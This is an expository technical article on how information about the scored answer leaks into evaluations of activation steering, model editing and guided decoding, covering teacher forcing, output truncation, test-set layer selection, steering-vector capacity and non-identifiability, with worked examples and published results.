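# Target information leakage when evaluating activation steering and model editing

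## How the target enters steering, editing and guided decoding

Activation steering, model editing and guided decoding change what a trained language model writes without training it again from scratch. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. Model editing makes a small change to the model, usually to its weights, to replace one fact or behaviour and leave the rest alone. Guided decoding changes how the next word is chosen without changing the model. Each of these interventions has a target, which is the fact, word, answer option or behaviour that the researcher wants to see in the output.

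Researchers usually judge an intervention by comparing the model's output with a stored correct answer, the reference output. Suppose someone edits a model so that it places Seattle's Space Needle in Paris, then asks it where the Space Needle is. If the model answers "Paris", the edit has succeeded in a sense, but the editing algorithm was given the word "Paris" from the start. Target leakage occurs when information about the scored answer reaches the output or the score by a route that would not exist when the method is used as researchers recommend. Whether the Space Needle test involves leakage depends on what the tester wants to conclude from it and on how the answer reached the output or the score.

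### From text to token probabilities

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, its hidden state. The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the state of token $i$ after layer $l$ as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

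Here $a$ is the contribution of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m$ is the contribution of the MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. These internal values are called activations, and the running sum $h$ is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into one number, called a logit, for each entry in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

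The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. A decoding rule picks the tokens. Greedy search takes the most probable token at every step, beam search keeps several partial sequences, and sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Steering changes $h$, the editing methods below change the weights that produce $m$, and guided decoding changes the output probabilities.

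### Contrastive activation addition

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) wanted to increase or decrease seven behaviours in Meta's Llama 2 Chat models, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility (willingness to accept changes). They started with a set of questions that each had two answer options. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with option A for yes and option B for no.

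To build a vector, they make two copies of each question. One copy ends with the letter of the option that shows the behaviour, and the other ends with the other letter. They run the model on both, read the activations at the letter's position in some layer $L$, and subtract. The steering vector is the average of these differences over the dataset $D$:

$$v_L = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_p,\,c_n)\in D} \big( a_L(p, c_p) - a_L(p, c_n) \big)$$

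where $p$ is the question, $c_p$ the letter that shows the behaviour, $c_n$ the other letter, and $a_L$ the activation (a different quantity from the attention term above). When the model later answers a user, they add the vector, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, at every token position after the prompt: $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v_L$. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the behaviour.

The target first enters through the construction data. The two examples in a pair differ only in the answer letter, so the difference between their activations contains both the letter and whatever the model has computed about the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues note that activations in this format always separate by letter, which they call letter clustering. They find layers where the activations also separate by behaviour, starting about a third of the way through the model.

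Some simple algebra gives an idea of when the letter matters. Suppose that each difference is a behaviour part $b$ plus a letter part, which equals $e_A - e_B$ when A is the behaviour's letter and $e_B - e_A$ when B is. If A is the behaviour's letter in a fraction $q$ of the pairs, the average comes out as

$$v = b + (2q-1)(e_A - e_B)$$

The letter part cancels when $q = 1/2$ but remains in full when $q = 1$, so the vector then pushes the model towards "A" whatever option A means on the test. Real activations are unlikely to add up this neatly, but the problem can arise in practice. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines vectors for which "taboo" always had the letter A during construction, "normal" had B and "expected" had C. The activations are read just before the answer, after the model has seen the lettered options. A gain towards C could therefore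 come from the meaning "expected", from the letter, or from the option's row.

Target information can also enter through the choice of layer and steering strength. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer with multipliers of −1 and 1 and measured the effect on the 50 held-out test questions for each behaviour. They then reported the effect of steering on those same questions, so the test answers influenced the choice of layer. The resulting inflation is probably small, because the behaviours all peak at similar layers (around layer 13 in the smaller model) and choosing among a few dozen layers can inflate the result only so much by chance. Still, the 50 questions are no longer strictly held out. Gao and colleagues prevent this leak by fixing the layer, position and strength before they score any test encoding.

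Panickssery and colleagues also restricted the range of steering multipliers because larger ones made free-form text worse, according to both GPT-4 and human readers. Judging text quality this way requires no answer key. The paper's free-form questions also help with the letter problem, since those prompts contain no lettered options.

### Writing a new fact into the weights

Meng and colleagues' Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) is a "locate-then-edit" method. It treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). An edit is meant to replace the object with a new one, $o^*$, such as Paris.

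The "locate" part, causal tracing, runs the model on a factual prompt three times. The first run is normal. The second adds noise to the subject's tokens, which usually ruins the prediction. The third keeps the noise but restores a single hidden state to its value from the first run, to measure how much of the correct answer's probability this recovers. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the noise lowered the correct answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position MLPs had a much larger effect than attention (a peak of 6.6 points against 1.6), so ROME edits an MLP in a middle layer. Tracing uses facts the model already knows and doesn't involve the new object.

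The edit itself has three steps.

1. Find a key $k_*$ that stands for the subject. The researchers place about 50 short random texts in front of the subject's name, record the activation inside the chosen MLP at the name's last token, and take the average. The target is still absent.

2. Find a value $v_*$ that makes the model produce the target. Here the target enters directly. An optimiser searches for the MLP output $z$ that minimises

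$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

where $p$ is the factual prompt, the $x_j$ are random prefixes, and $P_z$ is the model's distribution with $z$ put in place of the normal MLP output. The first term falls as "Paris" becomes more probable. The second is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It uses a prompt $p'$ of the form "The Space Needle is a" to keep the model's general idea of the subject roughly where it was.

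3. Write the pair into the weights. If $W$ is the MLP's output matrix and $C$ summarises the keys of ordinary Wikipedia text, the new matrix is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, so the subject's key now retrieves the value that the optimiser tuned to produce "Paris". The change to the weights is a column times a row, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name. The factor $C^{-1}$ keeps the effect on the values retrieved by other keys small.

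ROME is one case of a more general recipe. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, write the goal of editing as a search for new weights $\hat{\theta}$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}_1\big(f_{\hat{\theta}}(x_i^*),\, y_i^*\big) + \lambda \sum_{j=n+1}^{n+u} \mathcal{L}_2\big(f_{\hat{\theta}}(x_j),\, y_j\big)$$

The first sum rewards the model for giving the new answers $y_i^*$ to the edit prompts. The second rewards it for keeping its other outputs unchanged, and its $y_j$ are the model's own current predictions, so no outside answer enters there. In their running example, the prompt is "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is", the old answer is French and the new one is English. They observe that the usual tests of edit success always take the tokens of the edit target as the correct answer, so "English" is both in the loss and the answer scored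 as correct. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) similarly describes ROME as taking the desired output as an input and optimising its probability.

### Changing the choice of tokens

Guided decoding needs no access to activations or weights. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, define it through a guidance function $\mathcal{G}$, which adjusts the model's next-token distribution in the light of a control condition $C$ (unrelated to the matrix above):

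$$P'(w_t \mid w_{<t}) \propto \mathcal{G}\big(P(w_t \mid w_{<t}),\, C\big)$$

In a simple version, $\mathcal{G}$ multiplies each token's probability by a classifier's estimate of the probability that the text will have some attribute if that token comes next. Suppose that, in a hotel review, the model assigns "terrible" a probability of 0.6 and "lovely" 0.1, while a classifier for positive reviews assigns them 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.09, so "lovely" becomes more likely than "terrible". FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation) works similarly. Other methods impose rules. NeuroLogic Decoding constrains which words appear in the output, and NaturalProver, which writes mathematical proofs, can enforce the use of particular background theorems.

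The target can enter through $C$. If a researcher copies "dog" and "frisbee" from the reference caption, requires the decoder to include them, and then measures word overlap with that same caption, the copied words account for part of the score. There is no leak when a user asks for those words, because the decoder would also have them in real use. The target can also enter through the guidance function $\mathcal{G}$. If $\mathcal{G}$ is the evaluation metric itself, or a model trained to imitate it, a high score may reflect only an effective search. In the crudest case, a program generates many candidates and keeps the one closest to the reference, which requires already having the answer.

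Contrastive decoding, a related family of methods, compares two sets of logits $z^+$ and $z^-$ and samples from $\mathrm{softmax}(z^+ + \alpha(z^+ - z^-))$. Some versions obtain $z^+$ by running the model with an extra document in its context and $z^-$ by running it without. The formula has no explicit target term, but the target still enters through $z^+$ if the document contains the reference answer. This may be fine when evaluating a system that answers questions from retrieved documents, but it is a leak when the result is used to support a claim about what the model itself knows.

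### Scoring against the reference

*Editing Large Language Models* (Yao et al., 2023) sets out the three main measures used in editing research. Reliability is the rate at which the edited model gives the target answer to the edit prompt. Generalization is success on paraphrases of that prompt. Locality, also called specificity, is the rate at which answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 question-answering edits, from three existing collections of questions. In one record, the edit prompt is "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and the target is "Horacio Coppola". The paraphrase asks who the spouse of Grete Stern was, and the locality question asks when the clock tower in London was built. Reliability and generalization share one reference output, which is the string that the editor received.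 Locality, as Yao and colleagues define it, compares the edited model's output with its output before the edit, so it needs no reference answer.

How the evaluator obtains the model's answer matters as much as the question. In autoregressive decoding, the model continues from its own earlier tokens, as it does in ordinary use. In teacher forcing, the evaluator feeds in the question with the correct answer and checks what the model would have predicted next at each position in the answer. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that this takes little compute because one pass through the model yields all the predictions. If the correct answer is "Horacio Coppola" but the edited model would have begun with "Walter", teacher forcing marks the first name wrong but still supplies "Horacio", which makes "Coppola" much easier to predict.

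Evaluators have often combined teacher forcing with a match ratio, the share of tokens that agree with the reference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an answer has five tokens and the model gets each one right with probability 0.8 when the preceding tokens are correct, independently of the others. The expected match ratio under teacher forcing is 0.8, but the probability that the model writes the whole answer unaided is $0.8^5$, about 0.33.

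The gap between teacher-forced and free-generation scores comes from giving partial credit for individual tokens. With greedy decoding and the same prompt, a model that predicts every target token correctly under teacher forcing will also generate those tokens on its own. A teacher-forced test that required every token to match would therefore be far less generous. For one-token answers such as "A" or "B", teacher forcing gives the model no part of the answer.

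Many evaluations also cut the output off at the length of the reference answer, which discards any repetition or contradiction that would have followed. Yang and colleagues count both practices as leaks of ground truth, and found that together they account for much of the gap between published editing scores and more realistic ones. Evaluation practice has started to change. For example, *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats autoregressive scoring as a core metric.

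A scorer can also supply the answer by comparing only two given options. In CounterFact, the dataset of deliberately false facts that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, an edit counts as effective when the model finds the new object more probable than the true one. A model could pass while giving both objects tiny probabilities and writing neither. Unedited GPT-2 XL passes in 22.2% of cases, so the baseline for measuring gains is well above zero.

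### Leakage depends on the claim

The term "leakage" comes from data mining and machine learning. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) uses it for information about the prediction target that the modeller should not legitimately have. The paper ties legitimacy to an explicitly stated modelling goal and recommends strictly separating learning from prediction. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. The relationship does not exist in the population the researchers make claims about, so performance looks better than it is. The paper collects reviews that found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers in total.

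Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a model that predicted hypertension partly from whether the patient used anti-hypertensive drugs. That information would not exist for a new patient without a diagnosis, and the prediction would be trivial for a patient already on the drugs. Whether an input is suitable depends on the task, and Kapoor and Narayanan leave that judgment to domain experts.

Their taxonomy has eight types of leakage in three groups: poor separation of training and test data, inputs that the model should not have, and test data from the wrong population. All three groups have counterparts in steering and editing. Choosing a steering layer on the test questions resembles selecting features on the test set. Teacher forcing gives the model an input it would not have in use. A steering test that keeps the lettered answer format of the data used to build the steering vector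 covers a narrower population than a claim about free conversation requires.

| Where the target enters | Example | A claim it leaves intact | A claim it undermines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction data | Answer letters in CAA pairs | The vector makes this letter more likely | The vector conveys a behaviour, whatever its letter |
| Optimisation loss | The new object in ROME | The method can store an association on request | The model has taken in the fact (if the test is the edit prompt) |
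| Layer and strength | A sweep scored on test questions | These settings suit these questions | New questions will show the same gain |
| Decoding | Required words taken from the reference | The decoder satisfies word constraints | The decoder finds the right content |
| Scoring | Teacher forcing, truncation | The model predicts each next token well after a correct beginning | The model will write the answer for a user |

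The dependence on the claim is easiest to see in editing, because an editor has to be told the new fact. Including the target in the loss is therefore not a flaw in the method, but it makes success on the edit prompt weak evidence of anything beyond storage. On CounterFact with GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues report an efficacy of 100.0% for ROME, but ordinary fine-tuning also reaches 100.0%, and MEND, which trains a second network to propose weight changes, reaches 99.1%. The methods differ more on neighbouring subjects, whose answers should not have changed. There, the true answer remains more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases with ROME, 40.4% with fine-tuning and 37.9% with MEND. Meng and colleagues remark that it is not hard to insert an association that the model can regurgitate.

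A stronger test is to ask about a consequence of the edited fact. After an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, for example, the model can be asked which country it is in. "France" does not appear in the edit's loss, so the edit does not train the model to produce that word directly. A correct answer is still not conclusive, because "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, and an edit that makes one more likely in general may do the same for the other. A consequence whose answer is less closely associated with the target word would be better evidence. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the model may hold the fact but be poor at the inference. One way to check is to state the fact in the unedited model's prompt and ask the same question.

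### Splitting a gain in two

That comparison is an example of a baseline given the same target: a simpler method that receives exactly the target information that the tested method received. It allows a rough division of any gain. Let $S_0$ be the score without intervention, $S_b$ the score of the baseline and $S_m$ the score of the method. Then

$$S_m - S_0 = (S_b - S_0) + (S_m - S_b)$$

The first bracket on the right is the improvement from the target alone, at least when the baseline uses it, and the second is the further improvement from the method.

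Suppose a researcher edits 100 new facts into a model, one at a time, and after each edit asks the model two questions, the edit prompt and a question about a consequence of the fact. The baseline is the unedited model with the new fact in its prompt. The numbers below are invented.

| Invented example: correct answers out of 100 | Edit prompt | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2 | 10 |
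| New fact stated in the prompt | 97 | 52 |
| Edited model | 99 | 60 |

On the edit prompt, the method gains 97 points, but simply typing the fact into the prompt gains 95. On the consequence questions, the gain is 50 points, of which 42 come from the target and 8 from the method. A paper that reported only the first and last rows would be accurate but would lead readers to overestimate the editing method.

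Subtracting the baseline can mislead in several ways. A baseline of 97 leaves room for a gain of at most 3 points, however good the method is. The 8-point gain on the consequence questions may also be partly luck. Suppose both models answer the same 45 questions correctly, the edited model alone gets another 15, and the prompted model alone gets another 7. A fair coin tossed 22 times gives a split at least that uneven about 13 times in 100, so a careful researcher would want more questions. The edited model also missed 7 questions that the prompted model got right, which the 8-point difference doesn't show.

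A weak baseline makes the method look better than it is. Panickssery and colleagues compared steering with system prompts and with fine-tuning. They acknowledge that more work on the prompts might have produced stronger effects, and that they did not optimise the fine-tuning settings. It can also be hard to give a method and its baseline the same target. A steering vector built from hundreds of labelled pairs and a one-sentence instruction may both concern sycophancy, but they carry different information, so a difference in scores may reflect the data more than the mechanism.

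Subtracting one method's score from another's does not reliably cancel leaks in the scoring either. Teacher forcing raises a score most when the model begins an answer badly and would not have recovered. There is no reason to expect two different methods to cause this equally often, so teacher forcing may add more points to one score than to the other.

A method can still be useful when the second bracket is small. A fact stored in the weights takes up no room in the prompt, and a steering vector's strength is easier to adjust gradually than an instruction's. These may be good reasons to prefer an intervention that only ties with its baseline, but they need support from measurements of resource use, control and side effects, because the score against the reference output does not measure these.

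## How much of an answer a single vector can carry

An intervention that can store the whole answer can get a perfect score by doing so. Experiments that optimise a steering vector for one particular text have found that it can hold much more than its size suggests. The vector is one list of numbers, 768 of them in the smallest GPT-2 model and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, and researchers usually describe it as a direction such as "more polite".

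### Making a frozen model write a chosen sentence

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, froze the weights of the smallest GPT-2, picked a target sentence $x$ of $T$ tokens and searched for the vector that made it most probable:

$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_{z} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z)$$

The method trains a separate vector $z$ for each target sentence. It starts with random numbers, adds $z$ to the model's hidden states, and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent to reduce a loss that measures how improbable the sentence is. The target therefore enters through the loss, as the new object does in ROME.

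The model received only a start marker and the vector, then decoded greedily until it produced an end marker or reached 1,024 tokens, so it got no help from the correct tokens or the length of the reference. The sentences came from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia, and were 5 to 128 words long. The score was BLEU-4, which measures overlap in runs of up to four tokens and equals 100 for an exact match.

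Vectors added in the sixth of the 12 layers scored 100 when applied at every step and 99.8 when applied only at the first. Vectors added to the input embeddings scored 34, and vectors added just before the final conversion to logits scored 6.7. If $U$ is the matrix that converts the final state $h$ into logits, adding $z$ to that state gives $U(h+z) = Uh + Uz$. The shift $Uz$ is the same at every step, so it can make certain words more likely but can't put them in order, which helps explain the score of 6.7. A vector added in the middle passes through later layers, which can make its effect differ from one position to the next.

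Subramani and colleagues also tested whether the vectors only memorise text. Recovery was best for sentences from books, worse for the same sentences in shuffled order and worst for random strings of tokens, so they concluded that the vectors make use of the language model as well. This does little to rule out leakage, because the model can guess part of a real sentence unaided, and a vector that stored only the rest would produce the same ranking.

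### Over a thousand tokens from one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) looked for the limit on how much text a single vector can carry in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They placed one trainable vector in front of a text, where a token's embedding would normally go, and optimised it for up to 5,000 steps with the model frozen. The texts came from old books, fan fiction published after October 2024 (to rule out texts the models had seen in training), and random sequences of dictionary words.

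They measured capacity in tokens and in bits. The token measure is the length of the longest text that the model predicts with at least 99% accuracy when given the vector. The bit measure, information gain, is how much the vector reduces the text's total cross-entropy, the number of bits needed to encode the text using the model's predictions. Information gain excludes whatever the model could have predicted without the vector.

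| Model | Book text, tokens | Random words, tokens | Book text, bits gained | Random words, bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 | 396 | 501 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

The random words are the important control because a model couldn't produce 792 tokens of unrelated words from its knowledge of English alone, so nearly all of that content must come from the vector. The two Llama models gain similar numbers of bits from books and random words, although they fit about twice as many tokens of book text. Fan fiction gave the same maximum as books for Llama-3.1-8B, so memorised training data doesn't explain the result.

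But Kuratov and colleagues measured accuracy with teacher forcing, where the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the 1,568-token test on Llama-3.1-8B and got 99.96% accuracy with teacher forcing, or fewer than one wrong token per text on average. Accuracy fell to 40.4% when the model had to generate the text from its own previous tokens. Errors tend to fall on the first or second token, and an error there makes the rest of the text go wrong.

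Tarasov and colleagues then optimised the vector for the first token alone, added the next token each time reconstruction was perfect, and continued until the optimiser failed. The model reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens exactly under greedy decoding, for a gain of 4,391 bits. Under a fair test, the capacity is therefore only modestly lower than originally claimed.

A vector that makes a model recite a text exactly can evidently interfere with the model's ability to use that text. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.9% normally and 40.8% with such a vector in front of the passage, even though the full passage was still in the prompt.

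### The arithmetic of the ceiling

A counting argument gives an upper limit. A vector of $d$ numbers at $b$ bits each has at most $2^{db}$ possible values. With a fixed prompt and greedy decoding, each value leads to one output. There are $|V|^L$ possible texts of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $|V|$, so a vector can exist for every one of them only if

$$|V|^L \le 2^{db}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad L \le \frac{d\,b}{\log_2 |V|}$$

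A vector of $d = 4{,}096$ numbers at $b = 16$ bits each can hold at most $db = 65{,}536$ bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17$ bits, so the vector can hold about 3,860 arbitrary tokens. A 20-token answer needs at most 339 bits, about half a percent of that capacity. A researcher who fits a separate vector to each test question can easily store the whole answer in it.

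Real capacity is much lower than this limit. The 4,866 bits that Kuratov and colleagues measured are about 7% of it. Capacity is lower because many different vectors produce the same text, and because the model has to be able to turn the vector into words. Tarasov and colleagues tested the model's effect by cutting Qwen3-8B down to its first few layers and briefly retraining what was left. The vector's size, and so the limit, stayed the same, but capacity rose from 119 tokens with one layer to 625 with eight and 774 with the full model.

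The measured figures are better read as lower bounds, because a better search may find more. Restricting the search to a 256-dimensional subspace fitted to each text raised the Llama-3.1-8B average from 1,438 tokens to 1,697. The figures also come from vectors placed at the input, and a hidden layer may have a different capacity. In GPT-2, Subramani and colleagues got a BLEU score of 81.7 from a single vector placed in the prompt, well below their near-perfect results in the middle layers.

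### One vector for many questions

Most steering research uses one vector for a whole test set, so storing the answers is harder because that vector would have to hold all of them. The table below shows how many answers of different sizes would fit in one vector, both at the theoretical ceiling and at a measured capacity of roughly 4,500 bits. The figure for ordinary prose assumes 3 bits per token, about the rate for the book texts above.

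| Type of answer | Bits per answer | Answers under the ceiling | Answers at measured capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 arbitrary tokens | 339 | 193 | 13 |
| 20 tokens of ordinary prose | 60 | about 1,090 | 75 |
| One letter, A or B | 1 | 65,536 | 4,500 |

A single vector cannot hold several hundred unrelated 20-token answers. For answers in ordinary prose, the ceiling alone doesn't rule this out, but the measured capacity makes it implausible. The answer key to 500 two-option multiple-choice questions, however, is only 500 bits, so counting bits cannot rule out that someone has optimised a shared vector to store it. The model would still have to match each question to its entry in the key.

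The way researchers build most shared vectors is a better reason to doubt that they carry individual test answers. Contrastive activation addition never fits the vector to those answers, and its averaging tends to cancel whatever the examples do not share. An option letter can still survive the averaging. Gao and colleagues found vectors whose effect follows the letter used to build them, even after that letter has changed meaning.

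Subramani and colleagues give an example of useful shared content. They averaged the vectors of 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews separately, then added the difference between the two averages to the vectors of new reviews. At a strength of 1.5, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". The shared difference changed the sentiment, while the mention of desserts came from the review's own vector.

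Shared vectors also have limits that have little to do with how many bits they can carry. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) study vectors taken from prompts such as "hot → cold, up → down, dark →" and inserted into a new prompt such as "big →". They argue that the vector acts like a single blended example, which restricts it to simple (rank-one) mappings from input to output. They built tasks that no rank-one mapping can solve, and the vectors failed on them in real language models. The mathematics covers only simplified transformers, so for full-sized models their argument remains a conjecture with experimental support.

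Testing on new items is a good way to detect whether trained parameters have stored information about the training items. Tarasov and colleagues trained one 256-dimensional subspace jointly on 50 texts, with separate coordinates for each text, and could store an average of 742 tokens per text. When they froze the subspace and fitted only the coordinates for 50 new texts, the average fell to about 9 tokens, because the subspace had adapted to the texts it was trained on.

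### Different vectors, same behaviour

The cramming experiments suggest that a vector can produce a given output without representing one particular thing, so the output does not reveal what the vector represents. Kuratov and colleagues optimised several vectors for each 64-token text from different random starts. Vectors for the same text almost never had a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular), and many were no more alike than vectors for different texts. Subramani and colleagues found that, in GPT-2's middle layers, vectors for the same sentence did cluster together, but many distinct vectors still produced identical output.

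Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, offer a general argument. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output logit changes when each activation changes slightly. For weak steering, the logits $o$ are approximately

$$o \approx o_0 + \alpha J v$$

where $o_0$ is the output without steering. If some direction $v_0$ has no effect, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then $J(v + v_0) = Jv$. The vectors $v$ and $v + v_0$ give the same output, as does $v$ plus any multiple of $v_0$, so behaviour cannot identify which of them is the "real" one.

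The argument assumes that the network is differentiable almost everywhere, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out the trait, that steering has some effect on the output, and that the linear approximation holds. It also needs the rank of $J$ to be smaller than the number of activations, because otherwise no such $v_0$ exists. This rank condition is the weakest part, since vocabularies are much larger than activation vectors and $J$ therefore need not have a low rank. Directions with small effects give only similar outputs, while the argument needs identical ones. $J$ also changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction with no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

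Suppose a test scores each question by the difference between two answer logits. To first order, each score then determines one weighted sum of the steering vector's entries. Fifty questions determine at most 50 sums, so a 4,096-dimensional vector can vary in at least 4,046 dimensions without changing any of the scores. A vector that encodes sycophancy and one that encodes the letter A could therefore produce the same results.

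Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, including formality and truthfulness. They added random perpendicular directions to each steering vector and scored the outputs with trait classifiers. The average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and effects below 0.2 are conventionally considered negligible. But in a separate test with different kinds of prompts, some differences reached about 0.7.

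Their logit measurements are less supportive. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector moved Qwen's logits about as far as steering did (53.0 against 53.1 for politeness). The paper emphasises that this is only 0.67 to 0.73 times the shift from replacing the steering vector with a random one. But replacing a vector with an unrelated one of equal length is a change about $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as adding a perpendicular one, so we would expect a ratio near 0.71 even if no direction were inert. Llama's ratios, from 0.47 to 0.68, are better evidence. The experiments support the claim that different vectors can get similar trait scores, but not that they leave the model's full output unchanged.

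Venkatesh and Kurapath also do not establish how large the inert space is. They estimated it from how activations vary across 200 prompts, and acknowledge that they did not show this to be the same as the space that $J$ ignores. Activations may hardly vary in some direction, yet pushing them that way can still strongly affect the output. Effective steering can go far outside the normal range. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) needed vectors 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change in activations.

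### From possible to actual leakage

Capacity arguments show that leakage is possible, but not that it explains a particular published gain, because a vector that could encode an answer may not do so. Near-perfect scores are to be expected when researchers optimise a vector for each test item using that item's reference answer.

*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) shows that an ordinary averaged vector can fall far short of the optimised ones. For each of 12 facts, such as "My dog's name is Pepper", Jumle ran two Qwen3.5 models on three follow-up messages with and without the fact, averaged the difference in late-layer activations, and added the average back in a later conversation. Although a short name needs only a few dozen bits, the models used the fact correctly and coherently in at most 15% of replies, against 96–98% when the fact was in the prompt.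 The vectors didn't improve accuracy on yes/no questions about the facts either.

At twice the strength, 86–89% of replies mentioned the fact without using it properly, mostly in loops such as "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". A scorer that only searched for the word "Pepper" would have counted these replies as successes. The vector carried the target word, but whether that would have inflated a published result depends on how the researcher scored the output.

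## Scoring the same edits without access to the reference answer

One way to measure how much a scoring procedure adds to a result is to score the same edited models again without it. Yang and colleagues did this for six editing methods, and their results are the main evidence on how much teacher forcing and length truncation inflate editing scores.

### Six methods scored twice

Yang and colleagues designed QAEdit around a plausible use of editing, correcting a model's wrong answers to questions. The questions come from Natural Questions (3,610 real Google searches), TriviaQA (11,313 trivia questions) and SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI). These collections contain only questions and answers, so GPT-4 identified each question's subject, which methods such as ROME need, and wrote a paraphrase of the question. The locality questions were drawn at random from ZsRE, an older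 question-answering dataset that editing researchers often use.

Before editing each model, they removed the QAEdit questions it already answered correctly, which left 10,213 to 12,715 questions, depending on the model. They also used 10,000 records each from ZsRE and CounterFact.

The models were Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b. Four of the methods change a model's existing weights: ROME, MEND, MEMIT (which extends ROME to several layers and many facts) and FT-M (which fine-tunes part of the model on the target answer). GRACE instead stores each edit in a lookup table and applies it when an activation matches. WISE keeps edits in a second memory, and a router selects which memory handles a question. MEND does not work with Llama-3-8b, so there were 17 combinations of method and model. Each edit started from the unedited model.

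The usual scoring gives the model the bare question, applies teacher forcing, stops at the length of the reference answer and reports the match ratio. The realistic scoring prefixes the question with a short instruction to answer it and lets the model continue from its own tokens. Generation ends at a full stop, a line break or an end-of-text marker, and GPT-4o-mini then judges the whole output right or wrong.

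| Average over 17 combinations (%) | Reliability, usual | Reliability, realistic | Generalization, usual | Generalization, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 95.6 | 43.8 | 79.2 | 40.0 |
| CounterFact | 96.5 | 55.7 | 40.5 | 28.3 |
| QAEdit | 95.6 | 38.9 | 77.9 | 35.1 |

Reliability falls by 41 to 57 points on all three datasets, so the difficulty of the new questions cannot explain most of the drop. The drop also varies widely between methods. On QAEdit, every method averages above 90% under the usual scoring. Under the realistic scoring, the four methods that change existing weights average between 44% and 61%, WISE averages 12%, and GRACE averages less than 2%.

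### How each leak hides errors

To obtain the model's output, teacher forcing uses the reference answer's tokens and length truncation uses its length, neither of which is available when someone asks a real question. The judge also sees the reference answer, but only after the output is complete, so the answer cannot affect the output at that stage.

A three-token answer shows the difference. Suppose the question is who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, the reference answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and each name is one token. (Real tokenizers would probably split the names further.)

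| What the model writes unaided | Teacher forcing | Own tokens, cut after three | Full output, judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Wrong |
| Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Wrong |
| Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Right |

In the first row, the model gets the first name wrong, but teacher forcing supplies the correct names as it goes, which lets it guess the next two. It therefore gets two-thirds of the credit for an answer it would never have given. In the second row, which resembles a real output that Yang and colleagues print, the repetition begins at the fourth token, and the evaluator does not score it.

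Teacher forcing always truncates the output, because it produces one prediction per reference token and none after the last. An evaluator can also let the model generate freely and still truncate the output, and can therefore remove teacher forcing first and truncation afterwards.

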